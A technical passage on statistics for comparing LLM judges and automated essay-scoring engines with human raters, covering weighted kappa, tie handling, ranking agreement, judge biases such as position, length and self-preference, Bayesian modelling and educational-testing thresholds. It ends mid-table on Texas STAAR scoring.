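Ordinary kappa treats a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong when the panel gave a 5. Weighted kappa gives each pair of scores a penalty:

κ_w = 1 − Σ *w*·*o* / Σ *w*·*e*

Here *o* is the share of answers with a given pair of scores, *e* is the share expected if the two raters scored independently, and *w* is the penalty for that pair. Linear weights use the distance between the scores. Quadratic weights use the squared distance, so a two-point error carries four times the penalty of a one-point error. Educational testers have set minimum values for the quadratic version. Alpha can also use squared distances, and *Rating Roulette* changes the distance rule to fit each benchmark's type of rating.

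AC2 extends AC1 by giving partial credit for near misses. On a five-point scale with quadratic weights, the credit is 1 − (difference)² / 16. AC2 is (*p*_a − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e), where *p*_a is the average credit earned. *p*_e is the sum of the credits for all 25 possible pairs of scores, divided by 5 × 4 and multiplied by Σ π(1 − π), where π is each score's share of all the ratings.

Suppose the panel gives 100 answers scores from 1 to 4, with 25 answers at each score, and the grader gives each answer one point more than the panel did.

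| Measure | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Agreement rate | 0.00 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | 0.67 |
| Gwet's AC2, quadratic | 0.77 |
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall | 1.00 |

For quadratic weighted kappa, the average squared difference is 1 and would be 3.5 if the scores were independent, so kappa is 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71. For AC2, the average credit is 0.94 and the chance credit is 0.73.

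All three correlations are perfect even though the grader never gives the right score, because a constant difference between two raters doesn't affect them. This is harmless if the developer only wants to sort the answers from worst to best. But a developer who releases every answer with a score of at least 4 would release 50 answers using the grader's scores and 25 using the panel's. The grader's leniency does lower quadratic weighted kappa to 0.71, but it is hard to tell from that value that the grader is wrong every time.

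Linear weights can also give the higher value. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports agreement between two annotators' counts of reasons for citations in court judgments as 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic ones. The annotators probably seldom disagreed but were sometimes far apart when they did. The quality ratings in the same paper were nearly all the same, and weighted kappa showed the same paradox as ordinary kappa for them.

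The choice of measure can decide which grader looks better. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six LLM judges with human raters for Bloomberg Law, a legal research service. GPT-4o came first on every measure. Llama 2 70B had the second-highest Spearman correlation, at 0.68, but gave the same rating as people only 26% of the time. Mistral had a lower correlation, 0.64, but matched people 42% of the time. Newer models can have the same problem. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that 36 had a correlation with human scores of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those also had a kappa with human raters similar to the kappa between human raters.

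Pradhan and colleagues recommend AC2 and rank correlations for skewed ratings because, they argue, alpha underestimates agreement there. But AC2 has the same weakness as AC1. If a hallucination score is almost always 1, a judge that always answers 1 would get a high AC2. Spearman's correlation would at least be undefined for that judge.

### Ties, invalid outputs and refusals to judge

In pairwise comparisons, the agreement measure has to account for ties. One option is to treat "A is better", "B is better" and "tie" as three labels, so that a tie is as wrong as the opposite preference. Another is to count only opposite preferences as disagreements. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports both measures for 150 pairs of research ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with people on 64% of pairs under the first measure and 90% under the second. Two people agreed with each other on 44% and 90%. The second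 measure can overstate how well a judge agrees with people, since a judge that called every pair a tie would score 100%.

A third option is to drop the ties, but this discards evidence. Zheng and colleagues found 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people after dropping ties, but doing so cut the number of votes compared by more than a third, from 1,343 to 859, and presumably removed many of the closest calls. *Ties Matter* (2023), a paper on machine translation, suggests reporting how many of the grader's ties people also called ties, how many of the human ties the grader found, and how often the grader ordered the remaining pairs correctly.

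A rubric may also let the judge answer "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch work through 100 decisions in which the human and the judge each use that option 20 times.

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Decisions counted | Agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave out | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Count as "not met" | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Keep as a third label | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Leaving out the "cannot assess" cases measures agreement only where both the judge and the panel reached a decision, which is a poor guide to the rest unless the refusals are unrelated to difficulty. Counting them as "not met" is reasonable if the software will do the same in use, but then an unsure judge can't be distinguished from a confidently wrong one. An unclear answer would also lose a point if the criterion is "cites a source" but avoid a penalty if it is "contains an error". If "cannot assess"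 is kept as a third label, the developer has to decide whether it is as far from "met" as "not met" is.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting, beside every figure, the share of ties, refusals and invalid outputs and how they were treated. A kappa of 0.7 means less if the judge declined to rate 40% of the answers than if it declined 5%. The courts' agreement rate similarly depended on the treatment of hung juries. A rising refusal rate can also be an early sign that the prompt no longer suits the outputs. If one rater gave every item the same label, Rao and Callison-Burch suggest reporting the counts and marking the correlation as not available, instead of dropping the criterion or entering a zero.

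### The same judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges, using 118 runs and about 541,000 judgments. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is labelled as better. They set the temperature to 0 and switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the models might do better in normal use.

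Raw agreement was higher than kappa by an average of 39 percentage points on MT-Bench, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Chance agreement is lower when labels are balanced, not higher as Norman and colleagues say. If two raters each use two labels equally, they agree by chance 50% of the time, but if both use one label for 95% of items, chance agreement rises to 90.5%.

With three equally common outcomes, correcting 85% agreement for chance would give a kappa of about 0.78, so most of the MT-Bench gap probably comes from leaving ties out of the raw rate. On RewardBench, chance agreement is about 0.5, so kappa is roughly 2p − 1, where p is the agreement rate. The gap between agreement and kappa is then about 1 − p, the judge's error rate, and it was small because the judges made few mistakes.

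RewardBench is also an extreme case of the prevalence effect. The standard software for loading it always puts the better answer first, so the correct label never varies and every judge gets a kappa of 0. Randomising the order gave kappas from 0.62 to 0.90.

The judges' ranking by kappa changed a great deal between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge in the top three on all three benchmarks. This is partly because the MT-Bench kappas were so close together that a small difference could move a judge several places, while those on JudgeBench were more spread out, from 0.27 to 0.88. The benchmarks also measure different things, preferences on MT-Bench and correctness on JudgeBench.

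Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa or alpha next to any raw agreement rate, showing each pair of answers in both orders, repeating each judgment at least three times, and using at least two benchmarks, one for preferences and one for correctness.

### Single answers and whole systems

A developer who uses a grader to rank systems can also measure agreement on the ranking. Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that the grader and the panel put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

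In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) measured both kinds of agreement on the same data. Five LLM judges reviewed 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for one of two anonymous answers. The answers came from nine systems, which form 36 pairs.

| Judge | Kappa on single comparisons | Tau on the ranking | System pairs in the opposite order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
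| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku agreed poorly with individual users' votes but ranked the systems almost as the users did. Errors that don't favour any system cancel out over many comparisons. On 22 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, 25 verdicts from either judge were enough to reliably identify the system users preferred, while eight of those pairs needed at least 50 human votes to do the same.

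The kappas are also lower than they would be with a better reference, because each comparison had only one user's vote and that user may have had unusual taste. Han and Kim left out comparisons that users called ties but kept the judges' ties, so the judges' ties, which made up 12% to 22% of verdicts, always counted as disagreements.

Averaging doesn't remove an LLM judge's consistent preference for one system over another, so a judge that agrees poorly with people on single items may also rank systems poorly. Researchers often defend LLM judges by saying that they can still produce a good ranking. Before collecting the final results, Han and Kim predicted that the median tau would be above 0.8. It was 0.67, and Luna's ranking was little better than a random one. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), averaging scores for each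 model brought LLM judges much closer to people on traits such as how guarded the model was, but agreement on deference remained poor.

High agreement on single answers doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. Suppose the panel and the grader each rate 100 answers from three systems.

| System | Panel passes | Grader passes | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 84 | 78 (wrongly fails 6) | 94% |
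| B | 82 | 82 | 100% |
| C | 80 | 86 (wrongly passes 6) | 94% |

Overall agreement is 96% and kappa is 0.86, but the grader reverses the ranking, so tau is −1. The grader and the panel pass the same total number of answers, so a test for overall leniency would find no difference. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports a similar result for search systems. Its LLM judges agreed with people on single documents about as well as LLM judges in earlier work, but they ranked every LLM-based search system above a group of reference systems that people had preferred.

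In the table, the grader treats the three systems differently. With more than two possible scores, a grader can get the ranking wrong even if it treats every system alike, as *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves. Suppose half of one system's answers deserve a 1 and half a 3, for an average of 2.0, while 90% of another system's answers deserve a 2 and the rest a 1, for an average of 1.9. A grader that always turns a 2 into a 3 and makes no other mistakes gives them averages of 2.0 and 2.8. This can't happen with pass/fail labels, as long as the grader passes good answers more often than bad ones.

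Pearson's correlation is a risky measure for rankings because one very bad system can dominate it. Suppose the panel passes 60%, 61%, 62% and 63% of the answers from four systems and 10% from a fifth. The grader passes 63%, 62%, 61% and 60% from the first four and 10% from the fifth. The correlation is 0.995 even though the grader reversed the order of the first four systems, while tau is −0.2. According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), machine translation researchers moved away from Pearson's correlation for this reason and adopted pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs ranked in the right order.

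Pairwise accuracy counts a swap between two nearly equal systems as a full error. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) introduced a softer version that compares how strongly the human and automatic scores favour one system. A one-sided test gives a p-value for each set of scores, and the score for the pair is one minus the absolute difference between the two p-values. If the p-values are 0.45 and 0.55, the two sets of scores favour different systems, but neither shows a clear difference. Pairwise accuracy gives 0 for that pair and the soft version gives 0.90. If the p-values are 0.01 and 0.99, the soft version gives 0.02, because the human and automatic scores clearly favour different systems.

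## Finding systematic differences between grader and panel

A grader can disagree with the panel at random or in a consistent direction, and only random disagreement shrinks when the developer averages over many answers. Suppose two systems are equally good, and the grader's random errors on single scores have a standard deviation of one point. The difference between the systems' average scores will typically be off by √(2/100) = 0.14 points with 100 answers from each system, and by 0.014 points with 10,000. If the grader also scores one system 0.2 points too high, that error stays at 0.2 however many answers it scores. The developer might dismiss a 0.2-point gap as chance with 100 answers per system, but with 10,000 the gap is 14 standard errors wide and looks like clear evidence that one system is better.

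### Severity and preference

A grader that differs from the panel only in severity is equally lenient or strict towards every system, so it usually still ranks the systems correctly. A grader that gives extra credit to some kinds of output, such as long answers, can change which system ranks first.

Suppose the 200 answers in the running example came from two versions of the chatbot, with 100 answers each.

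| | Panel passes | Grader passes | Grader wrongly passes | Grader wrongly fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version A | 60 | 72 | 15 | 3 |
| Version B | 60 | 56 | 5 | 9 |

The panel rates the two versions as equally good, but the grader puts A 16 points ahead of B. The 95% interval for that gap is about 5 to 27 points, so the gap is probably not due to chance. McNemar's test did not detect it because the test used only the combined totals for both versions. The agreement rates don't reveal it either, since they are similar, at 82% for A and 86% for B.

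Something about A's answers appeals more to the grader than to the panel. The known preferences of LLM judges suggest what to check.

### Position

Position bias is a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders tests for this bias. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge chooses a different answer when the order is swapped. In the MT-Bench tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the first answer at a rate 0.4 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 8.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

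Some flips, where a judge changes its choice after the answers are swapped, are due to randomness. If a judge chooses a given answer with probability *p* whatever the order, its two choices will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.5. A flip rate clearly above 50% therefore means that the order affects the judge's choices. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of 55.4% across judges from four older open-weight model families, and 78.8% for Gemma 2 alone. When the rate is below 50%, the developer can repeat the judgments without swapping the answers to see how many changes randomness explains.

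The bias can differ in direction between judges and in size between tasks. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons of summaries in which the verdict depended on the order of the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever answer came second in 794 of 908 such cases, and whichever came first in one. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found the same model only 4.1 points from 50%. A developer therefore can't rely on a published figure from another task.

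People can compare two pieces of writing with almost no position bias. No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judging of pupils' writing, reports that its human judges chose the piece on the left in 51% of 37 million decisions.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge on both orders of each pair and record a tie if its choice changes. Awuni and colleagues point out that this cancels the bias but also discards any real preference the judge had on the tied pairs.

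Position can also matter when a judge scores one answer at a time, because the prompt lists the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests this by rearranging the list so that each score appears equally often in each position. For a five-point scale, this takes ten versions of the prompt.

### Length

Length bias, a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality, seems to be much weaker now than in the first LLM judges. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.01 or less between the difference in length and the verdict for each of their 21 judges. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), where judges ranked five answers at a time, the longer answer beat the shorter one in 53.7% of the resulting pairs.

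Neither figure isolates length bias. Longer answers may win because they contain more useful information, or the bias may go unnoticed because the wordiest system is also the worst. A cleaner test makes answers longer without making them better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which some LLM judges gave long medical answers high scores even when the answers were paired with unrelated questions.

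A developer who already has panel ratings can also compare answers of similar length. Suppose version A of the chatbot tends to write long answers and version B short ones.

| | Answers | Panel passes | Grader passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version A, long | 75 | 45 (60%) | 60 (80%) |
| Version A, short | 25 | 15 (60%) | 12 (48%) |
| Version B, long | 25 | 15 (60%) | 20 (80%) |
| Version B, short | 75 | 45 (60%) | 36 (48%) |

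Among answers of the same length, the grader treats the two versions the same. It put A ahead only because A writes more long answers, and it would favour any other wordy system too. If A had written only long answers and B only short ones, the data could not have shown whether the grader favoured A itself or long answers.

### Confident tone

A judge may also prefer answers that sound confident. The developer can test this by writing a confident and a hedged version of each answer, with the same content in both. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) did this with job interviews. A Llama 70B model rated candidates as having at least basic technical competence in 7 of 11 confident interviews and 2 of 11 hedged ones. Eleven interviews of each kind are too few to establish the size of the effect, and newer judges may behave differently.

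Comparing the grader with the panel could miss a preference for confident wording, because people may share it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied too much on strongly worded answers in every language it tested. Rewriting answers to sound more or less confident reveals the preference in either the grader or the panel, as long as both rate the original and rewritten versions and no panel member sees two versions of the same answer.

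### Own model family

An LLM judge may favour its own answers or those of related models. To detect this, the developer needs to have every judge rate every system and then compare how different judges rate the same system. Checking only whether a judge ranks the answers it might favour first is not enough, because they may really be the best.

Awuni and colleagues did this with four model families, and no judge rated answers it had written itself. They measured support, the share of comparisons a judge decided in a family's favor, averaged over both answer orders. Qwen and Yi each got 7.6 points more support from their own family's judge than from the other three judges. Qwen's answers got 62.0% from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Looking at each judge alone would make Qwen look biased but not Yi, because the Qwen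 judge gave Qwen 16 points more support than it gave the other families on average, while the Yi judge gave Yi about the same support as the other families.

The algebra shows why the first comparison misleads. With four families, the support that judge *j* gives family *c* is

P(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

where b_c is the general strength of the family's answers and γ_jc is the extra support from this particular judge. Comparing a judge's own family *f* with the other families it rated gives 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff), which mixes strength with bias. Comparing judges on the same family gives 4/3 × γ_ff, because the strength of the answers cancels out.

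The second comparison showed all four families scoring higher with their own judge, by 3.4 points for Llama and up to 8.4 for Gemma. Adding human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons to the analysis barely changed the estimate, which suggests that better answers did not cause the effect. Familiarity may be part of the cause, since judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

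Newer models also favour their own answers. Ansari and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. All eight judges favoured themselves, ranking their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. Hiding the models' names doesn't remove this bias, since the 1.22 comes from rankings without names. Adding the names made the effect slightly smaller, by 0.09 places.

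The other judges are a biased baseline, though, because each one moves its own answer up and so pushes the other seven answers down. This would account for about 0.15 of the 1.22 places. A human panel would avoid this problem.

Poor judging can also look like self-preference. A model that gets a hard question wrong may fail to recognise a wrong answer to it, whether its own or another model's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally wrong one from a model of similar ability.

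### One model for all the differences

Sorting answers by length, system and tone soon leaves too few in each group. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, UK AISI, 2025) instead uses a Bayesian generalised linear model to estimate the effects together. The model adds up weighted factors and converts the sum into the probability of a rating. For pass/fail ratings, the sum is the logarithm of the odds of a pass, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), also called the logit, where *p* is the probability of a pass.

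The running example has 400 ratings, one from the panel and one from the grader for each answer. A suitable model is

logit P(pass) = β₀ + β₁G + β₂S + β₃GS + β₄L + β₅GL

G is +1 for the grader and −1 for the panel, S is +1 for version A and −1 for version B, and L is +1 for a long answer and −1 for a short one. The products GS and GL are interaction terms, which allow the effects of version and length on the score to differ between the grader and the panel. The table shows the coefficients that best fit the example, first without the length terms and then with them.

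| Coefficient | Without length | With length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β₀, baseline | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| β₁, grader | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| β₂, version | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| β₃, grader × version | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| β₄, length | – | 0.37 |
| β₅, grader × length | – | 0.37 |

The grader coefficient, β₁, measures severity. G changes by two between the panel and the grader, so the difference in log-odds between them is 2β₁. In the full model, 2β₁ is 0.25, so the grader's odds of passing an answer are e^0.25 = 1.28 times the panel's, averaged over long and short answers.

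The interactions measure how the grader's preferences differ from the panel's. Without the length terms, 4β₃ is 0.70, so the grader's odds of passing A relative to B are twice the panel's. This apparent preference for A disappears once the model includes length. The length interaction, 4β₅, is 1.47. Length makes no difference to the panel, so the grader's odds of passing a long answer are 4.3 times its odds of passing a short one.

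The panel passes the same share of both versions, but without the length terms the version coefficient, β₂, is positive, which is easy to misread as A being better. β₂ averages the effect of version on the panel's ratings with its effect on the grader's. The effect on the panel's ratings alone is β₂ − β₃, which is zero. The simplest model in *Skewed Score* that compares two systems has no interaction term, so a grader's preference would distort its estimate of which system is better.

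The Bayesian part adds a prior for each coefficient, which states what values are plausible before seeing the data. Dubois and colleagues mostly use a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Combining the priors with the ratings gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient, called a credible interval. UK AISI recommends this approach partly because evaluation data are often noisy or limited. To test a term, the developer fits the model with and without it, checks which version better predicts ratings left out of the fitting, and then checks whether the term's credible interval excludes zero.

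The model should also include a term for each answer, because the grader and the panel rated the same answers. If the 400 ratings were treated as unrelated, the interval for the apparent preference for A (0.70) would run from about −0.1 to 1.5, and the developer might dismiss a difference that the paired comparison detects.

Dubois and colleagues extend the model to scores from 1 to 10 by placing each rating on a continuous scale and estimating the boundaries between scores, so the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. With several human and LLM graders, the extended model estimates each grader's severity and the average severity of each group, and moves the estimates for graders with few ratings towards their group's average.

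The test for self-preference gives every combination of grader and system its own coefficient. There are then more coefficients than combinations, so the estimate of any one coefficient depends partly on the priors. A safer measure is how much more grader A favours system A over system B than grader B does, because the data determine this difference directly.

The model can also explain a low agreement coefficient. In one of the paper's examples, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero because the human graders gave consistently higher scores than the LLM graders. Alpha was much higher after each grader's severity was removed from the predicted scores, because the graders mostly agreed on which answers were better and differed in how strictly they scored. All the data in the paper are simulated, so its examples show how the method works but not how common such biases are.

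### A judge that scored one family higher

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* gives a real example of severity and possible preference occurring together. GPT-5 scored images, messages and jokes that people had made with help from GPT or Claude models. Three human raters per task scored 54 of the submissions on the same five-point scales, without knowing which model had helped.

| | GPT-5's average score | Human average score | Difference |
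| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made with GPT models | 3.85 | 3.52 | +0.33 |
| Made with Claude models | 3.56 | 3.40 | +0.15 |

(The last difference comes from unrounded averages.) GPT-5 was more lenient than the human raters towards both families, by 0.24 points on average. It was also 0.18 points more lenient towards its own family than towards the other. The paper's p-value of 0.07 applies to this 0.18, not to either difference in the table.

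That result is not significant at the 5% level, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 was impartial, because the implied 95% interval runs from about zero to nearly 0.4 points. The estimate is also large compared with the gap between the two families. GPT-5 scored the GPT submissions 0.29 points higher, while the human raters scored them only 0.12 higher. This didn't threaten the study's main findings, because the study balanced the two families across the conditions it compared. In a ranking of GPT against Claude, however, more than half of GPT's apparent lead could have come from the judge.

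Even a significant result would not have shown that GPT-5 favours its own family. With only one judge, the study can't rule out that GPT-5 favours some feature of the GPT submissions that other LLM judges would favour too. Having a Claude model score the same submissions would help to separate the two explanations.

### Judges that agreed with one another

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4 to analyse 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three prompts. Three senior law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) rated how thoroughly GPT-5.4 carried out each of four legal steps, compared with the court's own reasoning.

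The LLM judges agreed with one another more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09. But the judges' correlations with the students' average rating were only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges follow a pattern that models share rather than human judgment, and so can't replace human raters.

The students' low alpha makes this conclusion less secure. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, and Raina and colleagues attribute the low alpha to ratings crowded at the top of the scale. That may well be the cause, but such crowded ratings contain little information about which analyses were better.

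If we treat 0.09 as the correlation between two students' ratings, the reliability of an average of three is 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23. Even a judge that perfectly captured what the students' ratings had in common would then correlate with their average at only about √0.23 = 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is about two thirds of that maximum, and Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is one third. These fractions are only approximate because the calculation mixes different kinds of coefficient.

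The weak correlations therefore don't show that the judges were wrong, but they don't justify replacing the students either. Because models can share the same mistakes, the judges could all be wrong even though they agreed with one another.

The judges agreed with one another more than the students did on only one of the two graded qualities. On the other, conciseness, alpha was 0.08 among the judges and 0.11 among the students. Claude Opus 4.7 scored conciseness 0.54 points below the students' average and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored it 0.44 above, yet their correlations with that average were similar, at 0.24 and 0.28. Differences in how severely the judges score probably explain part of their low alpha, as in the simulation by Dubois and colleagues.

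The students and the judges ranked the three prompts in the same order, which is encouraging for a developer who only needs to choose a prompt. But three prompts have only six possible orders, so two random rankings would match one time in six.

More ratings of the same kind would make the students' average steadier without showing whether the students or the judges were better at spotting poor reasoning. Researchers could test that by planting known faults in some of the analyses, such as reliance on a national ruling that a higher court had overturned, and checking which group lowers its scores for them.

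## Score thresholds used in educational testing

Testing organisations had to decide whether a computer could mark essays long before anyone used an LLM as a judge. Many of them use limits from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012). An automated grader, usually called an engine in testing, must agree closely enough with human markers on three statistics.

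### The three limits

Suppose two people and an engine mark the same essays from 0 to 4. Each person's marks average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the engine's average 2.1 with a standard deviation of 0.9. The average squared difference is 0.40 between the two people's marks and 0.50 between the engine's and either person's.

Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed average squared difference to the one expected from unrelated marks. The expected value is the sum of the two variances and the squared difference between the averages. For the engine and one person, it is 0.9² + 1.0² + 0.1² = 1.82, so kappa is 1 − 0.50/1.82 = 0.73. For the two people, kappa is 1 − 0.40/2.0 = 0.80. The standardised mean difference between the engine and the person is the gap between their averages divided by the typical standard deviation, or 0.1/0.95 = 0.11.

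| Statistic | Limit | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted kappa between engine and person | at least 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Loss compared with two people | no more than 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.73 = 0.07 |
| Standardised mean difference | within 0.15 either way | 0.11 |

This engine passes. An engine with a kappa of 0.75 would fail the limit on loss of agreement if human raters reach 0.90 with each other, and an engine that is much too lenient or severe would fail the limit on the mean difference.

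The LLM judge in the running example would narrowly fail. With only two labels, weighted kappa equals Cohen's kappa, which was 0.66. The judge passed 64% of answers and the panel passed 60%, a small standardised mean difference of 0.08.

Williamson and colleagues also asked for evidence beyond agreement. The engine's abilities should fit the test's purpose, its results should hold across tasks and test versions, and its scores should relate sensibly to independent measures. If human essay marks correlate at 0.5 with pupils' later English grades and the engine's marks at only 0.3, the engine is probably missing something that people notice.

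The last requirement is to examine the consequences for all test-takers and for subgroups, because an overall average can hide serious harm to a small group. If an engine marks one pupil in five half a standard deviation too low and is right on average for the rest, the overall difference is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, which is within the limit.

### Why the same limit can be too strict or too loose

The limits are conventions. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, explain that 0.70 became the minimum because a correlation of that size attributes about half of the variance in scores to the engine and half to error (0.70² = 0.49). There is no reason half should be the right amount for every test. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) advises that there is generally no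 single acceptable threshold, because the right one depends on how people will use the scores and what harm could result. Bennett, LaMar and Mazzeo (2025), in *Technology-Based Assessment*, also treat a test's purpose as the central consideration.

A small sample can also leave it unclear whether a judge meets the threshold. In the running example, which has 200 answers, the 95% interval for kappa includes 0.70, so the judge's true kappa could be above or below the threshold.

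Weighted kappa also depends on how much the essays differ in quality. Suppose the same people and engine mark essays from a selective school, where each set of marks has a variance of only 0.5. If their errors are as large as before, weighted kappa falls from 0.73 to 1 − 0.50/(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.01) = 0.50, and the engine fails even though it marks no less accurately.

Noise in the human marks can make even an ideal engine fail. Suppose two markers' scores correlate at 0.5, and the engine gives each essay the average mark that a very large number of markers would give it. Half of the variance in one marker's scores is then error, and the engine's weighted kappa with that marker is 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 0.67. By contrast, careless marking makes it easier to meet the limit on how far the engine's kappa can fall below the kappa between two markers. If two markers reach a kappa of only 0.50, the engine needs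 just 0.40.

Rotou and Rupp (2020), in *Evaluations of Automated Scoring Systems in Practice*, include the quality of the human scores in an evaluation and call for professional judgement alongside the statistics. MI's *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing* discusses how human marking limits an engine's measured performance. MI supplied the engine for this trial on Australian pupils' essays and reported that the engine's scores were equivalent to human ones on all ten marking criteria.

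Agreement between an engine and human markers doesn't show that they measure the same quality. Page's program matched teachers' ratings while making little use of word order. A sample of ordinary essays may not reveal such a weakness, because few pupils write the kind of nonsense that can earn a high score from an engine. Casabianca and colleagues warn that the part of an engine's scores unrelated to human marks may be related to group membership.

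### Predicting the error-free human mark

One proposed remedy is to measure how well the engine predicts the average mark that an essay would get from a very large number of human markers. Testers call this average the true score, although it is only the markers' collective opinion and includes any bias they share. The measure is the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error in predicting the true score) / (variance of the true scores)

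A perfect prediction has a PRMSE of 1. Giving every essay the overall average mark has a PRMSE of 0.

Nobody can observe the true scores, but two human marks on each essay in a sample are enough to estimate the terms in the formula. In the first example, the average squared difference between two people's marks was 0.40. Each person contributes half of that, so the error variance of one person's marks is 0.20. The average squared difference between the engine's marks and one person's was 0.50, which includes that person's error. Subtracting that error leaves 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 as the engine's mean squared error in predicting the true score. The variance of one person's marks was 1.0, so the variance of the true scores is 1.0 − 0.20 = 0.80. PRMSE is therefore 1 − 0.30/0.80 = 0.625.

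This engine met all three of the older limits, but Casabianca and colleagues suggest avoiding engines with a PRMSE below 0.70 unless other evidence supports them. The ideal engine that failed because of noisy markers would have a PRMSE of 1.

Casabianca and colleagues also mention a real test item with a weighted kappa of 0.86 and a mean difference of 0.01, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. Their formula can't produce that combination from a single set of marks, because a kappa of 0.86 implies a PRMSE of at least 0.72 if the engine's and the person's marks vary about equally. The low PRMSE probably came from a different or smaller sample of responses, which is a risk whenever only some responses have two human marks.

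One study tested how low PRMSE can go before it affects pupils' results. It altered an engine's scores on a picture-description task from an English test for schoolchildren, then recalculated each pupil's overall result. The engine's original PRMSE was 0.986. On a shortened test with 16 items, 98.8% of pupils stayed at the same performance level, out of four, when the original engine scored the task instead of a person. Adding enough random noise to lower PRMSE to 0.46 reduced this to 90.0%. But 98.7% of pupils still kept their level when PRMSE was lowered to 0.68 by spreading out the engine's scores, so the cause of a low PRMSE matters as well as its value.

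Under the suggested thresholds, a PRMSE above about 0.95 leaves little room for an engine to add influences that human marks lack. Between 0.70 and 0.95, the decision depends on how much the task counts towards the total and what the result means for the test-taker. These figures rest mainly on one altered task, and the 0.70 threshold is partly a convention, borrowed from the usual minimum for human markers' reliability.

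PRMSE removes the effect of noisy markers, but it still depends on how much the essays vary in quality. At the selective school, the engine's mean squared error in predicting the true score is still 0.30, but the variance of the true scores is only 0.5 − 0.20 = 0.30. PRMSE is therefore 0, so giving every essay the average mark would be as accurate as using the engine.

### Sharing the marking in Texas

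Texas uses both people and an automated scoring engine to mark its state tests, known as STAAR. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million written answers from reading and language arts tests in grades 3 to 10. The tests included 16 short tasks, worth one or two points each, and eight essay tasks. Of the final scores, 28.2% came from people and the rest came from the engine.

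The engine scores every answer, and a series of rules determines which ones also go to a person. The table lists the rules in order, with approximate shares of all answers.

| Type of answer | Final score | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
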